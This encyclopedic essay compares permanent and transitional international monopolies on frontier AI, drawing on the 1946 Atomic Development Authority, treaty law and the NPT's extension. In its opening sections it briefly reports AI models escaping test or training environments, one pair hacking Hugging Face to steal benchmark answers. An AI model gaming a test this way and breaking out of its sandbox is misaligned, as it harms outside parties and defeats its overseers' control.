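# Permanent versus transitional international monopolies on frontier AI development

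## What an exclusive international AI developer would be

An exclusive international AI developer would be a single organisation, founded by several states, to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Those states would forbid everyone else under their jurisdiction to build anything comparable, and would share what the organisation produced. No such body exists as of December 2026. The United States proposed a nuclear precursor, the Atomic Development Authority, in 1946, and there have been several recent proposals for AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single high-security laboratory whose member states would outlaw all rival work. A draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global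 network of communications satellites.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the label moves as the technology does. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, though authors set the bar at different heights. Forethought sets it very high: the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks, and do them more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. Hausenloy and colleagues observe that the term has no agreed definition and repeat a looser formula on which outperforming humans at *most* economically valuable work is enough. Superintelligence lies further up, and means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. (American official usage has lately confused matters. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to write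 "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "AI", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.)

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an alignment failure from July 2026. While OpenAI was testing two of its models on a cybersecurity benchmark, they broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the benchmark's answers. The models were trying to get a high score, as they were meant to, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do it by cheating.

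### Why anyone wants a single developer

The case for an exclusive developer starts from competition. Safer designs take longer to build and may perform worse, a disadvantage that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". They expect a competitive market to favour less safe products, because connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power make it more capable and easier to sell. A company or country that slows down alone takes on this disadvantage while its rivals do not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that all hold back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading laboratories.

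The companies describe their own position in much the same way. OpenAI has said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company asking for shared rules has some reason to stress the disadvantage of acting alone, which makes its account less credible. The same complaint is more credible when employees of rival companies sign it together, as they did that summer.

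An exclusive developer could slow down without a rival overtaking it. Forethought sees the main benefit as being able to do so during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress self-reinforcing. It argues that even a few months' pause at that stage could be hugely valuable, because AI systems could by then also do far more safety research than human researchers manage today. Each month of delay would therefore allow more safety work than it would have earlier. The developer could also hold back particularly dangerous uses and more easily protect its models from theft.

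Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that a model's abilities may improve rapidly during training, so an auditor who examines only the finished model may be too late. Someone has to monitor the training itself and have the power to abort it. Their proposed laboratory would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would then expand slowly, and if the proof failed it would stop and wait for new evidence.

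There are serious objections to an exclusive developer, some of them from people who have proposed one. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which a monopoly risks. The Forethought note raises concerns about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Its author has since become more hesitant about the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now look more likely to solve alignment. If they do, racing is less dangerous than the argument supposes, and the case for a monopoly is weaker.

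Several developers working under a shared limit on the pace of development would gain much of the same extra time, without putting all frontier development in one institution. The main advantage of a monopoly over this arrangement is that it is easier to enforce. Instead of judging how fast each laboratory is moving and whether its safeguards are good enough, inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone outside the permitted body is training a large model. They would still have to check this in every country with large data centres.

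### Why computing power is the usual lever

Both proposals set a limit on computing power, or compute. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, and a compute threshold limits how many anyone may use to train a model without permission. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023. Forethought's draft treaty sets it at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

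An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^27 operations would therefore occupy 100,000 of them for nearly four months, even if every chip ran constantly. An installation of that size is too big to hide in a basement, and Hausenloy and colleagues base their case for focusing on compute on this physical bulk. Data and algorithms vary between systems, but every AI system needs computing power, and chips are easy to detect. Most AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. In 2023 Lennart Heim, a specialist they cite, estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably nearer 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

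To enforce the limit, governments would require cloud providers to block any training run above it. As a backup, they would keep a register of advanced chips and deny these chips, their designs and the machines that make them to countries that stayed out of the agreement or broke its rules. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest using two thresholds instead of one. Training runs above the lower threshold would require audits and reporting, and those above the higher one would be prohibited by default.

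The method's weakness is that compute measures capability only indirectly. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP when states sign the treaty would need about 10^24 ten years later, and a fixed limit would no longer catch it. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that the body should lower the threshold over time, and Forethought would likewise let its organisation adjust the figure. But a falling threshold covers smaller and more common machines, so more people would face more inspection, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the threshold may eventually become unworkable.

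### What the monopoly would cover

"Monopoly" could mean a body's exclusive control over developing the models, holding their weights, running them, or earning money from them. Only exclusive control over development is essential to the idea, so "exclusivity" below refers to a rule about who may build the models.

Forethought's draft shows how far the four can be separated. The new organisation would contract one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need its approval to train a model above the threshold, and would have to train it under oversight to verify that they were not giving it the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation would own the finished models, but it would encrypt the weights and distribute them in parts among the founding members. Countries outside the organisation that had respected the training limit and had not attacked members could pay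 to use the models it chose to make available. They would use an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without possessing a copy. Investors would share the profits in proportion to their stakes, and the draft reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population.

The separation is imperfect. Anyone who obtains the weights can train the model further, so a body that published them would give up part of its monopoly on development. Paid access also weakens the monopoly, though more slowly, because a rival can "distil" a strong model by training its own on the strong model's answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation among the ways Chinese companies benefit from American models.

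Three other institutions often come up in discussions of an exclusive developer. A non-exclusive joint laboratory, like the European particle-physics centre CERN, pools its members' money and equipment but leaves everyone else free to build a rival. An inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks what others are doing and develops nothing itself. A licensing regulator allows any developer that meets its conditions to proceed.

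### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have not founded an exclusive international developer of frontier AI, but the politics changed quickly in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research.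 It found that much less is known about how far automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous that would be, but still judged some preparatory policy warranted.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models now so that work on the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another. The White House responded on 29 September with its Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Under it, each company's safeguards would have four layers, among them checks by evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level. The accord is voluntary, though Trump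 described it as "morally binding". Basu called it a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws.

Two more proposals followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI may improve AI, and regulate the overall pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly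 less capable. The estimate comes from one model with contestable assumptions, but it is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even an extra year or two would be too little. He estimates that a safe transition needs many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement.

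Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal the same day. They want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. Nobody would be allowed to pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

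All of these measures would slow, inspect or cap several developers rather than replace them with one. They are relevant to a single developer mainly because some of the same mechanisms would serve both. For example, a government that can verify a slowdown in another country's data centres has much of what it needs to verify a ban.

If states did go that far, they would have to decide how long the ban should last, and there are reasons to decide this before founding anything. A government may agree to give up its own frontier AI industry for fifteen years but refuse to give it up permanently. The choice also gets harder to revisit once the body is running, because by then it has the best models and the people who know how to build them, its former competitors have disbanded their teams, and the members with the largest stakes have the least reason to close it. The American plan of 1946 set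 no end date for the authority it proposed, while Forethought asks only for "at least a short-term monopoly". Founders would have to choose between such terms before anyone knew how hard alignment would be.

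## The Atomic Development Authority of 1946: a monopoly with no planned end

In January 1946, five months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired them. The others were three industrial executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

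*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or operate everything in the atomic field that could lead to a bomb, and nobody else could lawfully do the same work. A revised version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, became the official American position that June. No government has yet given such backing to a proposal for an exclusive AI developer.

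### Why the consultants rejected inspection

All five consultants concluded that the simpler scheme they began with would fail. Under it, countries would develop atomic power for themselves, promise not to build bombs, and let international inspectors check that they kept their word. But a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for weapons, and most of the steps from uranium mine to power station are also steps toward a bomb. An inspector in a national plant would therefore have to judge what its operators meant to do with the product.

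Barnard and colleagues thought this hopeless in practice. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few able people would want such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A government that believed its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

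The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. Other governments would not need to wait for proof of a bomb programme. The consultants accepted that a country might hide one mine or one laboratory, but they thought the whole chain from ore to weapon was too large to conceal. A ban on large training runs outside a single AI developer would similarly be easier to police, because the run itself would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

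The consultants also meant the monopoly to remove the motive for cheating. Rich uranium deposits were few, and they expected competition for them to be fiercer than competition for oil. They reasoned that states would have less to fear from one another if no state could own the ore or the plants. They had much weaker grounds for this political hope than for the physics in the rest of their argument.

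### How the Authority would have worked

The consultants started with uranium because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. A body that controlled all of it would control every route to a bomb. Thorium cannot sustain a reaction by itself, but anyone with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to produce more explosive material. The consultants put both under the Authority so that a small amount of uranium escaping its control would do less damage.

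The Authority would survey the world's deposits continuously, own or lease the useful ones, and run all the mines and refineries. It would also operate the uranium enrichment plants and plutonium production reactors, and it alone would research atomic explosives. The consultants called these activities "dangerous". Their test was whether an installation, as built or after subtle alterations, would solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon.

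Everything else could stay in national or private hands, under licence where necessary. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Universities could run small research reactors. Countries could build large power stations, provided they used "denatured" fuel, in which other isotopes spoil the material for a bomb but leave it usable in a reactor. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out, so its staff would have the right to enter any building that held it. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

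*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* gave political reasons for keeping the monopoly narrow. It said that a monopoly over the whole field "would be hard to live under" and that the resulting irritation might in time erode support for the security system. It added that competition outside the Authority would help keep the Authority's staff from becoming inbred and bureaucratic. Even so, about half of all atomic power would have belonged to the Authority. Safe power stations would burn fuel made in the dangerous plants reserved for the Authority, and those plants would generate about a kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe stations.

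Denaturing was the weakest part of the technical scheme. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, and that new bomb designs might make denatured material usable. They were right to worry about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which had once seemed unsuitable for weapons.

The Authority would have had no army to defend its plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the country around it, so it proposed that the charter spread plants and stockpiles across countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be obvious at once, and that government would still need a year or more to build enough bombs to affect a war. Countries would therefore get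 plants for strategic reasons, even if others needed the electricity more. The host country could choose the site within its borders and would take over the electricity at the plant.

### Why the controller also had to be a developer

Barnard and colleagues argued that an agency that held the legal monopoly over dangerous work but left most of that work undone would soon be unable even to enforce its monopoly. Inspectors cannot search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were easy to find because they were enormous and used a great deal of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required such plants to be that way. If someone invented a smaller method, the Authority had to know about it first. It therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade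 it.

They applied this even to bombs. The design of atomic weapons was in its infancy, and they thought it dangerous for everyone to remain ignorant of what was possible. Since they did not want rival states to do the research, the Authority would have to do it. The Authority would also recruit good scientists more easily if it built reactors than if it only audited them. Some inspection would happen in the course of other work, since an engineer who visited a licensed power station to advise on its design would notice if something was wrong.

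Much of this carries over to AI. An inspectorate that trained no frontier models of its own might fail to recognise a more efficient training method that let developers stay below its compute threshold. But this explains only why the controller must develop the technology, not why everyone else must stop. The consultants based that further conclusion on separate claims about national rivalry and about how much easier it is to detect a forbidden activity than a forbidden purpose. The need for expertise also lasts as long as there are violations to detect. If an AI body gave up its exclusive right but went on policing other developers, it would still have to build advanced systems or find another way to keep up with them.

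### What came in stages and what had no end

Both American texts discuss timing, but almost entirely in terms of how the Authority would begin. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had to decide how quickly to give up its weapons, plants and secrets. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants at first wrote little about this, and Acheson's committee insisted on more. Vannevar Bush, a science administrator on the committee, argued that surrendering the American monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets in a stronger position. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, he said, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

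The consultants therefore added a chapter on the transition. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, then of the production plants, and finally of weapons research. The United States would hand over its knowledge in a similar order. Negotiators would need some theoretical information at the start, and Acheson's committee estimated that this might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was set up, and industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the committee declined to say when.

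Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept this arrangement. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that control would take effect in stages and that the charter should fix the stages or how to move between them. At each stage, the United States would yield to the Authority as much national control as that stage required.

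All of these stages moved power from states to the Authority, and neither text provides for moving it back. When the consultants sought arrangements with "a reasonable prospect of validity for the next decade or two", they were discussing whether uranium and thorium would remain the only materials worth controlling, not how long the Authority should last. If other materials became usable, the Authority would take charge of them as well. The consultants also expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to shift "in either direction", and Baruch too called for constant re-examination of it. An activity could therefore return to national hands if new knowledge showed that it was harmless, but the Authority would keep its exclusive right over everything still classed as dangerous.

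The consultants considered only failure as a way the Authority might end. They proposed spreading its plants across countries, partly as insurance against the collapse of the Authority or the United Nations, but they planned no orderly closure. Calling the monopoly permanent is an inference from that silence, though their reasoning supports it. The danger came from the properties of uranium and the rivalry of nations, and they had no reason to expect either to disappear by a given year. Handing enrichment plants back to governments after twenty years would have recreated the situation the Authority was meant to prevent.

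### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He wanted no country to be able to veto these penalties. The United Nations Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action by the Council, so a guilty member could have protected itself. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

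This made the monopoly more binding than the consultants had designed it to be. They had seen the Authority as a warning system and left governments to decide how to respond to a violation, probably by war. Wu reports that when Baruch's group proposed sanctions, Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed the idea, apparently because they thought sanctions unworkable in the political circumstances. The American position on the veto had also changed abruptly. During the Charter negotiations, the United States had strongly supported the veto because it refused to let other countries order American forces into action.

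Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer, proposing a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Arrangements for control would come afterwards. He rejected any weakening of the veto, and in July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The Soviets also objected that international ownership and management would interfere in a country's internal affairs.

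Gromyko's complaints about time concerned the start of the scheme. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he said that the American plan put off the prohibition of atomic weapons "for an indefinite period of time", because a complete system of control had to be built first. He also said the plan was meant to give one country a monopoly. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the safeguards, and nobody had set a date for that. American negotiators replied, in effect, that a ban without safeguards would disarm only the side that obeyed it.

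Documents from Stalin's papers suggest that he did not object to permanence itself. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed that the Soviet position include "permanent international control" with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he added only that atomic control should be separate from the control of general arms reductions, because the latter would be temporary. On paper he accepted permanent inspection, which is much less than a permanent monopoly, and he may not have wanted even that. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

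The United Nations commission nevertheless approved a report based largely on the American plan on 31 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority had already softened the original design, and no longer thought it essential for the Authority to own mines or ore in the ground. Their second report, in September 1947, described the Authority's ownership of materials and plants as a trust for all member states, with treaty rules to limit abuse. The Soviet Union made small concessions too, and offered that year to let the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Wu cites a historian's view that the Americans could have explored this opening. By May 1948 the commission was reporting a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

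The negotiating states never got as far as debating how long the monopoly should last, so their failure to agree does not show that states will never accept a permanent one. A fixed term would not have resolved the disputes over the veto, the foreign managers or the American stockpile, and it would hardly have persuaded a government that expected to have its own bomb in a few years.

### What replaced it

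The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Governments and companies own the mines, enrichment plants and reactors, so the agency has no monopoly over anything dangerous. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries that have accepted its safeguards do not divert material to weapons.

The consultants had seen "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection alone, and they were partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, where the agency had been inspecting declared facilities for years. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. But most countries with reactors have not built bombs, and no one has used one in war since 1945. This record shows that the choice between an international monopoly and insecurity was less stark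 than the consultants believed, though it does not prove that inspection works well by itself, because alliances, deterrence and political pressure account for some of it.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons from the episode for other powerful technologies. They conclude that a frightening enough technology can win broad support for radical schemes of international control, though that support may be fragile and cynical. They expect secrecy to play a large and perhaps harmful part. Technical experts can have great influence if they understand politics, and public opinion can favour cooperation, though it is often badly informed and easy to manipulate. Policymakers in these years seem to have improvised more than they followed a grand strategy.

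The negotiations support the point about secrecy. The commission's scientific committee found no technical reason to think control impossible, but it relied largely on information the United States had released. The Soviet representative therefore called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if the companies with the best models were the main source of evidence about what those models could do.

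### How far the analogy holds for AI

Uranium is heavy, scarce and easy to count, and a theft leaves the owner with less of it, but a thief can copy a model's weights in full and the owner may not notice. This difference undermines the consultants' method of protecting the Authority from its own hosts. They could safely put plants in several countries because a government that seized one would still have a year's work to do. A government with a complete set of weights and enough chips could run the model almost at once. Forethought's plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members is meant to address this problem.

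Advanced chips are a better match for uranium than model weights are, since few companies can make them. But the consultants wanted to build their system around "firm anchor points" in scientific knowledge, and the amount of uranium a bomb needs depends largely on physics. A compute threshold is much less firm because it has to fall as training methods improve.

The consultants could also separate most of the benefits of atomic energy from most of the danger. They thought its greatest benefit might turn out to be in medicine or basic research, and nearly all of that work could go ahead outside the monopoly because it did not need bomb-grade uranium. The separation is harder with frontier AI, because the same abilities that let a model do useful research or write good software can make it dangerous, and almost every industry has uses for them. Leasing denatured fuel somewhat resembles selling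 access to a model while keeping its weights, but customers would depend on an AI monopoly for far more than just half of one source of electricity. The warning that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under therefore applies more strongly to AI.

By 1946 everyone knew that atomic bombs worked, and physicists could list the steps needed to build one, so the consultants could say exactly what states should give up. They wrongly predicted that fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, would not be possible on earth for the foreseeable future, and the United States set off a fusion explosion six years later. The error would not have ruined their scheme, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so control of uranium would have covered both. The founders of an AI monopoly would know much less about what to control. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is and how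 quickly automated research would speed up progress, and therefore about which activities are dangerous.

Alignment research might also allow a monopoly on frontier AI to end, if the main danger is that developers cannot control their own systems. The consultants in 1946 had no comparable scientific result to wait for, because no discovery could make enriched uranium safe in the hands of a government that wanted a bomb. Much of their reasoning would still apply to AI if the main danger is what governments or other groups would do with systems that obey them perfectly, since solving alignment would not remove that danger.

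## What "permanent" and "transitional" mean in a treaty

If alignment research could one day make a monopoly on frontier AI unnecessary, the founders would have to decide how it could end under their treaty. Negotiators have five main ways to specify how long an exclusive right lasts. The clauses in this table are invented examples for an AI developer.

| Kind of duration | Example clause |
|---|---|
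| Permanent by declaration | "The Organisation's exclusive right shall be of unlimited duration." |
| Silent on duration | No clause. The treaty grants the exclusive right and never mentions an end. |
| Lasting until a condition is met | "The exclusive right shall end when the Council certifies that members can develop such systems safely." |
| Fixed term with a vote on renewal | "The exclusive right shall last fifteen years, after which members may vote to renew it." |
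| Interim, with a deadline | "The exclusive right is provisional, and members shall agree on a definitive arrangement by 1 January 2035." |

A treaty creating a permanent monopoly would either state that its duration is unlimited or have no clause on duration. *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, a 1989 commentary by Graham, the American arms-control agency's general counsel, gives examples of both. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has "unlimited duration". The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have no explicit clause, but lawyers assume that they are unlimited too. Graham adds that governments accepted such terms partly because they could still withdraw in certain circumstances.

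Transitional arrangements differ in how firmly they commit members to ending them. Some end when a condition is met, with no set date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. A fixed term has an end date, but the members can vote to move it. An interim arrangement commits members only to negotiate, and they could agree on a permanent monopoly. The negotiations could also run late, as they did for Intelsat, which started under interim agreements in 1964 and whose definitive agreements took effect only in 1973.

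### What exactly comes to an end

The ban on other developers, the organisation itself and a state's membership can each end without the others ending. If the ban lapses but the organisation survives, the organisation becomes one developer among several, with a large head start. If the members dissolve the organisation but keep the ban, nobody may build frontier AI.

A state that leaves the treaty regains its freedom to train large models, while the ban still binds the remaining members. According to the legal commentary *Article 56*, denouncing a bilateral treaty ends it for both states, but a state's withdrawal from a multilateral treaty ends only that state's participation. A monopoly could continue largely unchanged if Portugal left, but if the United States or China left, the treaty might remain in force while the monopoly ended in practice.

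Lifting the ban also does not settle who gets the models. Under general treaty law, termination frees the parties from future duties but does not affect the rights they acquired while the treaty was in force. In Forethought's draft, the founding members each hold part of the encrypted weights. Unless the treaty said otherwise, they could argue they were entitled to keep them, and every other country would start far behind. Negotiators could require the organisation to license, publish or destroy its models when the ban ends, but they would have to write that requirement into the original treaty.

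### The default rules for a silent treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties that have no provision for ending. It also covers treaties that found international organisations, subject to each organisation's own rules. The British government's official print, FCDO (1980), contains the relevant articles in full. The United States has not joined the Convention, but Graham notes that it accepts many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

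Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty that doesn't provide for ending or leaving it cannot withdraw unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. An AI charter that, like the American plans of 1946, had no such provision could therefore be harder to leave than one that declared itself permanent but included a withdrawal clause. A single member could also keep the monopoly legally in force by withholding its consent, even if all the others wanted to end it.

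Article 62 allows a party to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Suppose researchers solved alignment twenty years into a treaty with no termination or withdrawal clause. A government could say that it had joined only because nobody could control advanced AI. The other members could reply that everyone had discussed this possibility during the negotiations, and that the duty not to train large models had not changed.

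Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests another case that might qualify, in which a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This case has the same problem, because anyone drafting such a treaty would worry about outsiders from the start.

A silent treaty could far more easily collapse after a breach than end because it had achieved its purpose. Under Article 60, if one member commits a material breach, the others can unanimously suspend or terminate the treaty. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret superintelligence project surely would.

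### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a fixed term that became permanent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and now has no end date. It bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons, and commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have unlimited duration, and their 1965 drafts provided for this. Italy's negotiator objected that this would imprison future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed renewable terms instead, with a right to leave at the end of each. Switzerland thought nuclear science was moving too fast for an unlimited commitment, and did not want to be bound by one if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. According to the Acronym Institute's *The NPT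 and Early RevCons* (2000), West European governments also feared being permanently bound while other countries built bombs. Bunn (1994), who helped negotiate the treaty, adds that Germany and Italy relied on their American alliance in place of bombs of their own, and that the alliance was not of unlimited duration either. Governments asked to close their AI laboratories permanently could raise nearly all of these objections.

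Under the compromise of January 1968, a conference would meet after 25 years, and a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for several. They could not end it immediately. India and Nigeria nevertheless spoke in the 1980s as if the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, a government lawyer, answered that it would continue even if the conference reached no decision. He was defending his government's interest, but the record supports him on the main point, since Egypt had accepted the clause only on condition that it could not be used to end the treaty after 25 years. The majority could still have chosen a short final extension and let the treaty expire afterwards.

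Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, describes the campaign that followed. Before the conference, a campaign group estimated that 79 countries favoured indefinite extension and another 37 leaned towards it. American and Russian officials spent 1994 and 1995 collecting more votes. Graham, by then an ambassador, visited more than fifty countries, and President Clinton appealed directly to Nelson Mandela. South Africa had proposed a series of fixed periods, each beginning only after a positive vote. Mexico suggested the reverse, that the treaty continue unless a later conference voted to end it.

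On 11 May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. The decision, United Nations (1995), records only that a majority existed for indefinite extension. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that states were far from unanimous. Malaysia's delegate denied that there was a consensus and believed that a secret ballot would have gone the other way. Nobody can test that belief, but 111 states, well over half the membership, had put their names to the proposal for indefinite extension. Malaysia and Nigeria would have preferred rolling 25-year periods. China supported permanence but said that it must not perpetuate the nuclear powers' right to keep their weapons.

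In return, the doubters got a stronger five-yearly review, a list of disarmament goals that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East, according to Kimball and Rydell's *The NPT in 1995* (2020). A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". Bunn had warned a year earlier that countries without nuclear weapons would lose bargaining power by agreeing to an indefinite extension, and later events partly support his warning. The review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the five nuclear powers worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the conferences of 2000 and 2010 did agree on disarmament steps, and the main quarrel in 2026 was about Iran. The treaty remains in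 force for 191 states, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

Countries that joined an AI monopoly without controlling its models would be in a similar position. They would have the most leverage just before a renewal decision, and would lose it by voting for permanence. A scheduled decision also need not include the option of ending the treaty. The 1968 text of the NPT required the parties to meet and choose, but only among ways of continuing it.

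### Finke's survey of exit conditions

Finke studies how an agreement to limit AI should loosen or end, a question earlier proposals mostly did not address. Finke calls any condition that raises the limit a relaxation condition. A termination condition, which ends the agreement for good, is a special case.

Finke's survey covers arms control and environmental treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about fourteen years, after which any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason. The START treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for fifteen years, with five-year extensions. The survey also covers the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The environmental agreements are the Paris Agreement and the Vienna Convention on the ozone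 layer with its Montreal Protocol.

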